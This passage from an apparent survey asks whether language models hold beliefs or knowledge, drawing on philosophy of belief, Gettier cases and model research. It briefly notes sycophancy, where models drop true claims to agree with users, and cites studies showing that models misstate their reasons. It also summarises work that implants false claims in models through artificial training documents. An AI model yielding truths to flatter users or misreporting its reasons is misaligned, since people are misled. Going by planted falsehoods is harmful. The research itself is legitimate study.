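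Later work attributes the failure to how models are trained. Because they normally learn by predicting the next token, a sentence that puts a description before a name trains them to predict the name from the description, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. In a controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes that models understand inverse relations well enough and fail because of word order.

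These remedies may not produce a single fact that works in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in masked words. The models could answer reversed questions only if training had sometimes made them predict the name or thing the question asks for. Without that practice, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they tried this. The hidden states for a fact and its reversal were also far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two entries, though a nonlinear link might exist. Two entries can still carry the same proposition, but a model could then lose one and keep the other.

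The newest models have a much smaller problem. Calderon and colleagues found that, of the facts GPT-5 could reproduce in their original Wikipedia context, it recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers take this to show that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it. However, a multiple-choice question supplies the name, so a model that can only get from Oasis to the Boardwalk can still work out which band played there by checking whether each option leads to the club. Reasoning before answering may help in the same way, since the model can suggest candidates to itself.

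### Consequences nobody has thought about

If a model gets a consequence of a claim wrong, what we can conclude about its beliefs depends on whether believers must believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Philosophers call this requirement closure, and the possible-worlds account of belief implies it. If S is the set of worlds that a believer leaves open, believing P means that P is true in all of them, or S ⊆ P. If P entails Q, then P ⊆ Q, so S ⊆ Q and the believer also believes Q.

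The possible-worlds account makes every believer logically omniscient. Anyone who accepted the basic rules of arithmetic would already believe that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and nobody would learn anything from a proof. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the account, replied that one person can have several belief states without combining them. The person believes everything that follows from any one state, but may miss what follows only from two together. The model that answers "Sydney" and plans the trip to Canberra would fit this description if one state guided its answers and another guided its itineraries.

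Stalnaker also saw that closure can produce odd results even when the reasoning is easy. In 1700, William III of England believed that England could avoid a war with France. If England could avoid a war with France, it could avoid a nuclear war with France, but it would be strange to say that William believed England could avoid a nuclear war.

Giving up closure altogether is no better. Few people have ever considered whether zebras in the wild wear overcoats, but almost anyone would deny it at once, and it seems wrong to say that they had no view until somebody asked. William Lycan examined several definitions of such tacit beliefs in 1986 and found problems with the simple ones, such as that a person who would agree if asked may form the belief only because of the question. Mark Crimmins suggested in 1992 that people tacitly believe a proposition when they think and act as they would if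 they explicitly believed it, with an entry for it in memory. Robert Audi argued in 1994 that philosophers count too many things as beliefs. On his view, a person may have only a disposition to believe that zebras don't wear overcoats, and form the belief when the subject comes up.

These views differ on what a consequence test measures. On Crimmins's view, a model that reasons as if it had never heard that zebras don't wear clothes does not believe it, even tacitly. On Audi's view, a right answer may show only that the model can form the belief when asked, and a wrong answer need not count against its believing the facts that imply the right one.

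### The platypus test

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, apply a demanding version of closure to language models. They take it from Crispin Sartwell, a philosopher who defines knowledge as true belief but holds that no belief can exist in isolation from others. On their definition, a model believes⁺ a proposition *p* exactly when

1. it believes *p*, meaning that it assigns *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives;
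2. it believes every *q* that *p* implies; and
3. it believes no *q* that implies not-*p*.

If *p* is also true, the model knows it. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, so no person or machine could fully meet the second condition. Fierro and colleagues therefore propose testing a sample of the consequences in practice.

Fierro and colleagues give the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed with the proposition. It also said that platypuses have fur, which they treat as a consequence, although it follows only with the further premise that mammals have fur. The model then said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues combined these two answers into one proposition, which implies that platypuses are not mammals. They concluded that the model fails the third condition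 and so does not know that platypuses are mammals.

The contradiction depends on how we read "mammals do not lay eggs". Linguists call such a sentence a generic. "Birds fly" is another, and people accept it while knowing about penguins. Read as a generic, the claim about mammals says roughly what is normal for them, and it's compatible with the platypus and the echidnas, the only mammals that do lay eggs. Read as a universal claim, it has the form

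∀*x* (*x* is a mammal → *x* does not lay eggs),

and one egg-laying mammal refutes it. The universal reading is the only one that conflicts with the model's other answers, and the question "Do mammals lay eggs?" does not call for it. A biology teacher might well answer "no" and then mention the exceptions.

Fierro and colleagues partly concede this. They also define a weaker kind of knowledge, based on the work of J. L. Austin, which requires only that the relevant consequences probably hold. They say the model does know by that standard that platypuses are mammals, because the claim about mammals is "true most of the times". But if the claim allows exceptions, then it doesn't imply that platypuses are not mammals, and the model passes this part of the stricter test as well. A better question would be "Are there any mammals that lay eggs?" If the model answered no and kept its other answers,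 it would have contradicted itself.

Even then, the verdict would be too harsh. The same three answers also imply that platypuses do not lay eggs, since they are mammals and mammals don't. So the model would not know that platypuses lay eggs either, and it would lose two pieces of knowledge because of one false generalisation. People are frequently inconsistent like this, often reasonably. Suppose a historian makes 300 independent claims in a book and is 99% sure of each. The chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she sensibly believes that the book contains a mistake. That belief and any 299 of her claims imply that the remaining claim is false. If we combined her beliefs as Fierro and colleagues combined the model's answers, we would conclude that she knows none of the claims in her book.

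### Facts that no training text stated

It is hard to tell whether an ordinary model worked out a consequence or found it in its training text. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further on text they wrote themselves, which gave the distances between "City 50337" and real cities. Three distances are generally enough to fix a city's position, but no statement identified the city. After training, the models could say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about it, such as which country it was in, without writing out any reasoning first.

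In other experiments, a model trained only on the results of coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and one trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. The results were unreliable, especially with the weaker model and more complicated patterns, but they show that a model can sometimes state a truth that appears nowhere in its training text.

A model can identify a city from scattered distances but cannot reverse a sentence it has learned, plausibly because only the first ability helps it predict its training data. Connecting City 50337 with Paris makes every further distance easier to predict, so training strengthens the connection. When every training sentence gives a composer's name before a piece of music, being able to recall the name from the music does not make any of those sentences easier to predict.

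Researchers can also study consequences by editing a model's weights. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for instance, the model should also identify him as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp, and its answers about unrelated facts should not change. The editing methods they tested often failed to make the related changes, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

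The simplified edit given earlier suggests why, since it changes the output most for inputs that resemble the one it targets. A question about Lily-Rose Depp's siblings starts from a different name, so the method doesn't ensure that the answer will change. The failure is therefore better evidence about editing than about whether a model also learns the consequences of the facts it learns in ordinary training.

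Training can do better than these edits. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a model new facts. Repeating the same sentence left a large gap in accuracy when questions required the model to apply a fact, combine it with others or reason about what would follow if things were different. Training on varied restatements, questions and implications narrowed the gap to 3–4 points. Some of these examples might have given away the conclusions, but training on 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact also helped. Variety did not help with questions in the reverse order in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, which used 30 paraphrases of each invented fact.

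## When stored information counts as belief

The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, and their widths often reflect past rainfall, but a stump has no beliefs about either. Language models carry a great deal of information too, so anyone who says that a model believes something needs to say what else belief requires.

### Information without belief

The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined information strictly. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when

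P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows, and *k* alone leaves the probability below 1. Dretske insisted on certainty partly because information has to survive copying. If a photocopy made it 91% probable that the original said something, and the original made some fact 91% probable, the photocopy might make the fact only 0.91² ≈ 83% probable. To keep the standard within reach, he ignored far-fetched possibilities, such as a voltmeter's spring behaving like silly putty.

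Unlike a belief, information in this sense can't be false. Dretske, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, but a child may believe it is a square without believing it is a rectangle. Someone can also have information without being able to use it, like a novice who watches litmus paper change colour but knows no chemistry.

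Dretske defined belief by function. During learning, an internal structure acquires the function of carrying a certain piece of information, and that function determines its content. If something else later activates the structure, the result is a false belief. To count as a belief, the structure must also single out one piece of information and discard the rest. After a quick glance round a room, your visual experience may contain the information that 28 people are there, but you don't believe that there are 28 unless you count them.

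Training might give a model's internal states jobs of this kind, but it is not obvious which jobs. Suppose some state determines which city the model names as a country's capital. If its job is to track capitals, it malfunctions when it leads the model to answer "Sydney" for Australia. But developers initially train models to predict text, so the state's job may be to track what people write, in which case it could be working properly when the model answers "Sydney". The two jobs require the same answer for most facts, but they differ where people often write something false.

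An independent researcher, Alex Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, asked how anyone could tell from physics alone that knowledge was building up in some part of a closed system. One definition he considered was mutual information,

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − H(*X*, *Y*),

where H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify a state. Suppose that an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places in a shipping container, and a computer with a camera finds it and records where it is. The computer's memory and the object's location then share three bits of information. But light from the object also strikes the computer's case and disturbs its molecules, so in principle the case could carry just as much information about the object as the memory does. Mutual information doesn't distinguish information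 that a system can use from information that it can't.

Flint, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), then tried defining knowledge by its effect on behaviour. His test is to move a system into a different environment without warning and compare its performance with how it would have done had it started there. For example, a go-kart that uses a camera to plan for the next bend will drive badly if somebody swaps a right turn for a left at the last moment, which shows that it had knowledge of the turn. A go-kart that drives until it bumps into a wall will do no worse than usual, even if it records everything its sensors detect, so the test distinguishes having a model of the track from only storing data about it.

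The test that information counts as knowledge only if action depends on it fails when a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. Flint thought it would be strange to deny that the map was knowledge. A natural fix is to ask what the crew would have done with the map if they had needed it. The test needs the same fix for language models, because a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it.

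### Theories of belief and the trip to Canberra

Philosophers have three main theories of what makes a state a belief, and these lead to different conclusions about the model that answers "Sydney" but plans the parliament trip to Canberra.

Jerry Fodor defended the view that beliefs are relations to internal symbols, notably in *Psychosemantics* (1987). On this view, to believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia is to have an internal symbol that means that Canberra is the capital and plays the role of a belief, combining with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires to cause action. The same symbol in another role would be a hope or a supposition. Fodor thought these symbols had parts, like the words in a sentence, which would explain why people who can think that Sydney is bigger than Canberra can also think that Canberra is bigger than Sydney.

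On Fodor's view, the model's answers are only evidence about what is inside it. The model may believe that Canberra is the capital if an internal representation with that meaning guides the itinerary, even though word association produces the direct answer. But it doesn't have the belief if the itinerary comes from a link between "parliament" and "Canberra". The answer and itinerary could be the same in both cases.

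On Schwitzgebel's theory, belief is a cluster of dispositions, regardless of what is inside the system. The cluster includes dispositions to speak and act in certain ways, to draw certain conclusions, and to have certain feelings, such as surprise when things turn out otherwise. The model has some of the dispositions of believing that Canberra is the capital and lacks others, so it is in between believing and not believing, like Ben and the closed bridge. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject this theory and dispute that it handles such cases better than its rivals. Someone who thinks beliefs are internal items can say that Ben had the belief all along and failed to retrieve it when he got into the car, and the same explanation may fit the model.

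The third approach starts from the task of interpreting someone. As Chalmers recounts, Donald Davidson introduced "radical interpretation" in 1973, in which an interpreter works out what people believe, want and mean from their behaviour alone. David Lewis replied in 1974 with an interpreter who must work out the same things about a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Daniel Dennett later argued that something has certain beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent with them reliably predicts what it does.

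Interpreters have to assume some rationality because different combinations of belief and desire can explain the same behavior. Someone who says Australia's capital is Sydney may believe it and want to be truthful, or may believe the capital is Canberra and want to mislead. The interpreter looks for the combination that makes the most sense of everything the person does.

A plausible reading is that the model believes Sydney is the capital and knows that parliament sits elsewhere. It would then be treating Australia like the Netherlands, where parliament also sits outside the capital, and both the answer and the itinerary would be rational. The further tests suggested earlier, in which a user asks for trips to the High Court and foreign embassies, would not rule out this reading, because the Dutch supreme court and most embassies in the Netherlands are also in The Hague. A better test would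 use a task that depends on which city is the capital, such as planning a tour of the world's capitals. If the model sent the tourist to Canberra, this reading would fail.

### Is next-token prediction enough?

In his influential 2022 paper *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan argued against attributing beliefs to language models. When people ask a model who first walked on the Moon, he wrote, they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a huge body of text. He argued that belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood, which requires updating beliefs on evidence from the world, and a bare language model has no contact with the world beyond its text. He was more open to attributing beliefs to larger systems that combine a language model with cameras or other sources of evidence.

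His argument is weaker against many current systems, which search the web or run a program and then correct their answers. But this correction normally happens within a conversation and leaves the weights unchanged, so the system that updates on evidence may not be the same thing as the trained model.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein reply to the sceptics in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). They argue that language models meet the main conditions of several theories of what it takes for an internal state to represent something, including theories based on information and on function. A model's task is to predict the next token, but it can do this in different ways. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to track a board from nothing but lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein also think that having beliefs and desires requires robust dispositions to act, but they found the evidence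 that models have these inconclusive.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They reject arguments of the form "it is just a next-token predictor" because a low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a high-level one, just as being made of cells doesn't rule out people having beliefs. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that answering questions is evidence of knowledge, and that knowledge implies belief. They reply to objections about models' mistakes by noting that people make mistakes too.

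This method works best when a system's behaviour all supports the same conclusion. In the Canberra case, the ordinary observations conflict. A sceptic can also deny that a model literally "answers" questions in the sense that implies knowledge. The argument does establish that the objection that a model is "just predicting tokens" can't settle the matter by itself. The sceptic needs to name something that belief requires and models lack.

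### Standards for an internal belief

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state represents a model's beliefs, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Researchers might, for example, find a way to read a score from the hidden states whenever the model processes a statement, with high scores for statements it supposedly believes.

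- **Accuracy.** The scores should mostly be right on subjects where the model ought to do well. People have false beliefs, but if the scores bear no relation to the truth, there is little reason to think that they measure belief.
- **Coherence.** The scores should respect logic. Read as probabilities, the scores for "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" should add up to about 1, and a claim that joins two statements with "and" should not score higher than either of them.
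- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading scores should work across subjects. If one pattern of activity marks true statements about cities and an unrelated pattern marks true statements about chemistry, researchers may have found two subject-specific features and no general state of belief.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its output. Changing the state should change what the model does.

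A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Othello-GPT's representation of the board does well on accuracy and use, since probes read it correctly and altering it changes the predicted moves. It provides little evidence about uniformity because the network deals with only one subject. Truth probes for language models have often failed on coherence or uniformity.

The standards draw on more than one theory. Fodor's view requires an internal item with the right effects, so it supports the standard of use. The demand for coherence resembles the rationality that Davidson's interpreter assumes. Someone who accepts a purely dispositional theory could reject the whole project, because on that theory a system might have a belief without any single state that represents it.

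### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, applied the interpreter's approach without looking inside the models. They gave each model descriptions of cases in which something was either true or false, and asked about each case in 16 ways. They reasoned that if the model acts on a belief, an observer should be able to infer a single degree of belief from some of its answers and use it to predict the rest.

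They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social-science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

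One of the 16 prompts asked for a probability, and two asked the model to choose from a scale or a set of ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came in groups of three that should all lead to the same choice. For example, the model might have to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 10%, decide whether to screen when missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless test, or accept or decline a bet that won nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1).

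The inferred number *z* lies between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder treated it as a latent variable, a quantity that an observer can only infer. Their statistical model assumes that once *z* is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of each other, so *z* has to account for everything they have in common. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, it assumes that

logit P(yes | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*),

where logit(*z*) = ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) and *β*ⱼ is positive, so a higher *z* always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(*z*) = −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ*, which gives its threshold for that decision. The average probability that the model reports is assumed to equal *z*, which fixes the scale.

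Suppose *z* is 0.2 (odds of 0.25), *β* is 2 and the model follows its instructions exactly. If the instructions set a threshold of 10% (odds of 1/9), the odds of a "yes" are (0.25 × 9)² ≈ 5.1, a probability of about 84%. If the threshold is a third (odds of 1/2), the odds of a "yes" are (0.25 × 2)² = 0.25, a probability of 20%. The model would therefore probably answer "yes" at the first threshold and "no" at the second, even though its degree of belief is the same.

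For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted these formulas on most of the cases and tested them on the remaining fifth. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and vice versa. For the most capable of the nine models, which included two versions of GPT-5.6, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

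Two further checks strengthen the result. The formulas predicted the strongest models' decisions well even when the fitting had not included the domain or the way the decision was worded. Giving each case two numbers, or allowing more flexible formulas, hardly improved the predictions. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at better odds than they accepted for an equivalent decision worded differently, but the strongest model showed little of this difference.

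On an interpreter's theory of belief, this is good evidence that capable models have degrees of belief about such cases. It is much weaker evidence about their internal states. A simple program that calculated a patient's risk from age and weight and applied the user's threshold would do very well on the kidney questions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs, and they leave open whether belief needs a particular kind of internal state.

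The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A model's consistency therefore need not come from a stored opinion, since it could have estimated the risk from scratch each time and reached similar numbers because it was reading the same profile. In contrast, the answer to a question like the one about Australia's capital has to come from the weights, and the experiment doesn't test whether one number would predict a model's behaviour on such questions.

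### Reasons and implanted facts

Models seem to be worse at reporting why they chose something. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two options with four attributes each. In one theme, the options were drugs that scored low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and the model had to choose the one that would best improve patients' health over five years. The model also named the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, then tested these weights on 100 new problems.

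Across three themes and eight versions of four models, the weights predicted 80.4% of choices. But the models named the attribute that best explained the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time. This rate ranged from 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning, on choices between public policies, to 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning, on choices of software. When the researchers replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named the replacement.

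Part of the gap comes from the scoring. When the weights predict the wrong choice, the attribute supporting the predicted option generally can't be the model's stated reason for choosing the other. If models always name an attribute in favour of their own choice, the highest possible match is about 80%, and they reach about three-quarters of that. Guessing would also do fairly well, since often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. Freedman and Toni call the pattern "superficial belief", following Schwitzgebel's view of belief. The weights could equally reflect habits of choice or beliefs about which attributes help patients.

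In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in models and measured how deeply the models believed them. They looked at whether a model used a claim in related tasks, such as rough numerical estimates several steps away from it, and whether it kept asserting the claim when challenged or told to check its own answers. They also used linear probes to compare how the model represented implanted claims and facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

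Putting the claim in the prompt or editing a few weights, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, did not produce deep belief by these measures, but training on many artificial documents that presupposed the claim often did. Even this training worked poorly for claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. The model abandoned those claims more easily under pressure, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

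Suppose a developer trains a model to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. The claim conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, so most questions about planets will lead it back to the correct law. A false claim about an obscure festival conflicts with very little. This contrast suggests that an implanted claim behaves like a belief only when it fits with the rest of what the model has learned. The model may still have a state for the claim about gravity, but if it does, that state has less effect on what the model does.

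However, resistance to challenge is an imperfect sign of belief. People sometimes give up true beliefs under pressure, and a model may do so because its developers trained it to agree with users. The comparison with probes helps, but any faults in the probes also affect the comparison.

### Weights, conversations and personas

If a language model has beliefs, they might belong to the weights, to one conversation, or to a persona that the model adopts.

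It is natural to attribute lasting beliefs to a model's weights, since the same weights produce every answer. But they can also produce a speech for a medieval astronomer who insists that the Sun goes round the Earth. If everything the weights can produce counted as their belief, they would believe nearly everything and its opposite. One solution is to attribute beliefs to the persona, such as the astronomer or the helpful assistant that developers train a chatbot to be. The same persona can appear in many conversations, including ones that contain other personas.

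During a conversation, a model together with the text it has been given can gain beliefs that its weights alone lack. If a user supplies a news report that a minister has resigned, the model can take this into account for the rest of that conversation, but not in others.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, and gave five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. An observer who inferred a model's degree of belief from one piece of reasoning could usually predict something about decisions that followed another, but generally did better when the evidence and the decisions came from the same piece. The weights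 therefore determine part of what a model will say about a case, and the rest depends on the particular conversation.

The Canberra model may therefore not be inconsistent. One user might ask it for the capital and another for an itinerary. If beliefs belong to conversations, one conversation treats Sydney as the capital and the other may treat Canberra as the capital, as two people might disagree. If beliefs belong to the weights or to the assistant persona, a single believer has given both responses. Making both requests in the same conversation would make the comparison fairer, although the model might then change its second response to fit the first.

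### Knowing without believing

Radford's Albert correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he thinks he is guessing. He seems to know the date without believing it. In the original version of the story, the man had once learned such dates and forgotten learning them.

The theories of belief disagree about whether Albert believes the date. A follower of Fodor can say that the date is stored in Albert's memory and caused his answer, so he believes it without realising. On Schwitzgebel's theory, he is disposed to write "1603" when he must write something, but not to assert it confidently or rely on it. An interpreter might offer him bets. If he refused any bet that required him to be more than 30% sure, it would be hard to say he believes the date outright, even if he thinks 1603 is more likely than any other year.

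Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel asked members of the public about similar cases in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2013). In one, a student called Kate has studied hard for an exam, panics over the date of Elizabeth's death and writes 1603 as though it were a guess. Most people asked whether Kate knew the date said that she did, while most people asked whether she believed it said that she didn't. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel took this as evidence that someone can know something without believing it, which would be possible if knowledge is a capacity and belief a tendency.

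David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied in *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (2013) that people were thinking of what Kate consciously judged during the exam. When Rose and Schaffer worded the question to bring out beliefs a person holds without thinking of them, people were more willing to say that she believed it. In everyday English, "believe" also tends to suggest doubt, as in "I believe the shop is open". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers use the word without that suggestion. The surveys are therefore weak evidence against the philosophers' claim, since respondents may have meant something else by "believe".

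The difference between a capacity and a tendency still matters for language models. Faghih and colleagues credited a model with latent knowledge if it answered a question correctly under at least one of several wordings, which shows something close to a capacity. The stricter standard of Calderon and colleagues comes closer to measuring a tendency. A model that says "Sydney" to most users but "Canberra" when asked in the right way might know Australia's capital by the first standard and not by the second. But anyone who gives up the belief condition needs another way to rule out luck, since someone who drew "1603" out of a hat would give the same answer as Albert.

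## What would make a true belief knowledge

Requiring justified belief does not rule out luck either, as Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed in three pages.

In one of Edmund Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realize it. Smith's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it isn't knowledge.

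The argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from it. An obvious repair is to require that knowledge not depend on a false step, such as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job. But some cases have no such step. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a man mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and believes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but it is hidden behind a hill. Linda Zagzebski later argued that such cases will arise for any account on which a justified belief can still be false. To construct one, she starts with a justified belief that is false through bad luck, then adds some good luck that makes it true.

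### A right answer about a sculptor

Suppose a user asks a language model where Halla Brandsdóttir, an Icelandic sculptor invented for this example, was born. The model has retained nothing about her. It answers "Reykjavík" because most people with Icelandic names in its training text come from there, and the answer happens to be right.

This differs from Smith's case because the model has not relied on anything false. The parallel would be closer if the model had learned about a swimmer from Reykjavík with the same name and confused the two women. In both versions, the answer is right for reasons unrelated to the sculptor.

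The answer alone doesn't show whether the model remembered her birthplace or guessed it, because the word would be the same either way. A high score on similar questions doesn't show this either. Suppose researchers ask about 1,000 Icelanders, 700 from Reykjavík and 300 from elsewhere. The model remembers the birthplaces of 40% of each group and answers "Reykjavík" for everyone else. It gets 400 answers right from memory and another 0.7 × 600 = 420 by default, so it scores 82%, but more than half of its right answers are guesses. It scores 100% on the people from Reykjavík, although it remembers the birthplaces of only 40% of them.

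Rewording or translating the question may not help, because the name stays Icelandic and the default stays the same. Looking at the 300 people from elsewhere is more useful. The model gets only 40% of their birthplaces right, which is the proportion it remembers. This gives an estimate for the whole group, but it doesn't show whether the model guessed the answer about Halla.

Another method is to remove part of the question. As Fierro and colleagues report, Biran and colleagues (2024) excluded facts that a model could still predict when critical parts of the input were missing. If the model answers "Reykjavík" when asked only where "the Icelandic sculptor" was born, its answer about Halla may be a guess. But a model that has memorized Halla's birthplace may also answer "Reykjavík" when the name is missing, so this method also excludes some memorized facts.

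### What the guess lacks

Many philosophers say that a belief is justified by the believer's evidence. The model's weights reflect where Icelanders usually come from, which is evidence of a kind, but it would be the same for any other Icelander. Philosophers often deny that such statistics can give knowledge, however strong they are. Someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery has an excellent reason to think it will lose, but most would say she doesn't know it will until the draw.

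An evidence-based account also has trouble with memory. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't say where they learned it, and a model's weights contain no list of sources. If forgotten evidence doesn't count, a model that learned Halla's birthplace from ten good articles may not know it any more than a model that guesses correctly.

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism avoids this problem. In 1979 he proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, meaning that most of the beliefs it produces are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he left the required proportion vague, though it presumably has to be well above half. The believer need not know that the process is reliable or be able to defend the belief. On this theory, remembering a birthplace from mostly accurate articles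 gives a justified belief, while a default that is right 70% of the time is a borderline case. If the default were right 99% of the time, the belief about Halla would be justified, and we would need some condition beyond justification to explain why it isn't knowledge.

Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. Norman comes to believe, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief unjustified, even though the process that produced it never fails. Goldman later suggested that people judge a belief by comparing its source with sources whose track records they know, and that clairvoyance resembles sources they have learned to distrust. This may also help explain why people disagree about language models, since somebody who thinks of a model's recall as memory will be more willing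 to credit the model with knowledge than somebody who thinks of it as autocomplete.

Robert Nozick's 1981 account replaces justification with tracking the truth. It includes a condition now called sensitivity: if P had been false, S would not have believed P. Suppose Halla had been born in Akureyri. The guessing model would still have answered "Reykjavík", so it fails this condition. A model that had learned her birthplace from articles would have been trained on different articles and given a different answer, so it passes.

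Nozick had to add that the believer uses the same method in both situations. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but if he were ill, her family would tell her he was well to spare her worry. She would then still believe he was well, but she knows it now because she can see him. Similarly, if Halla had come from an obscure village, the articles might have left out her birthplace, and a model that now remembers it would have guessed "Reykjavík" instead. Its memory can still be knowledge, because the guess would have come from a different method.

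Sensitivity is difficult to test in a trained model because changing the prompt or editing the weights doesn't change Halla's birthplace or the articles about it. A proper test would train a second model on text from a world in which she came from Akureyri. Experiments with invented facts come closest, because researchers can change the fact and train again. Sensitivity is also no use in mathematics, since 245 + 382 is 627 in every possible situation.

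Ernest Sosa and others prefer a condition called safety: if S were to believe P, P would be true. But if Halla's parents never left Reykjavík, she could hardly have been born anywhere else, so even a guess that she was born there is safe. Some defenders of safety reply that the same method must not easily lead to false beliefs about other matters either. Guessing Reykjavík by default fails this requirement because it leads to false beliefs about people from Akureyri.

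Sosa also compares a believer to an archer. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa holds that a belief is knowledge when it is true because of the believer's competence. Smith's belief fails this test. The model's guess is less clear, because the model has some competence at predicting where Icelanders come from, and that is partly why it was right. A follower of Sosa would have to say that knowing Halla's birthplace takes a different competence, one concerning Halla.

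Zagzebski's version also requires a motive. On her view, knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue, which aim at the truth and reach it because of that aim. She describes a judge who follows an impeccable procedure but convicts an innocent man on false evidence. Somebody then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the right man is punished, but not because of what the judge did. It is unclear whether training gives a model anything like the aim of getting things right. Sosa's version is easier for a machine to satisfy because it requires only a competence.

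In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that knowledge can't be analysed into belief and other conditions, and that philosophers should instead use it to explain belief and evidence. His view suggests what to look for in the case of Halla's birthplace, though it gives no list of conditions to check. Williamson describes a burglar who spends all night searching a house because he knows that there is a diamond in it. If he had believed this only because somebody had falsely told him that the diamond was under the bed, he would have left after looking there. Knowledge tends to survive setbacks that mere true belief does not. So if a user mentions that Halla grew up in the north, we might expect the model to be more likely to change its answer if it was guessing than if it remembered her birthplace.

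### Which process has to be reliable?

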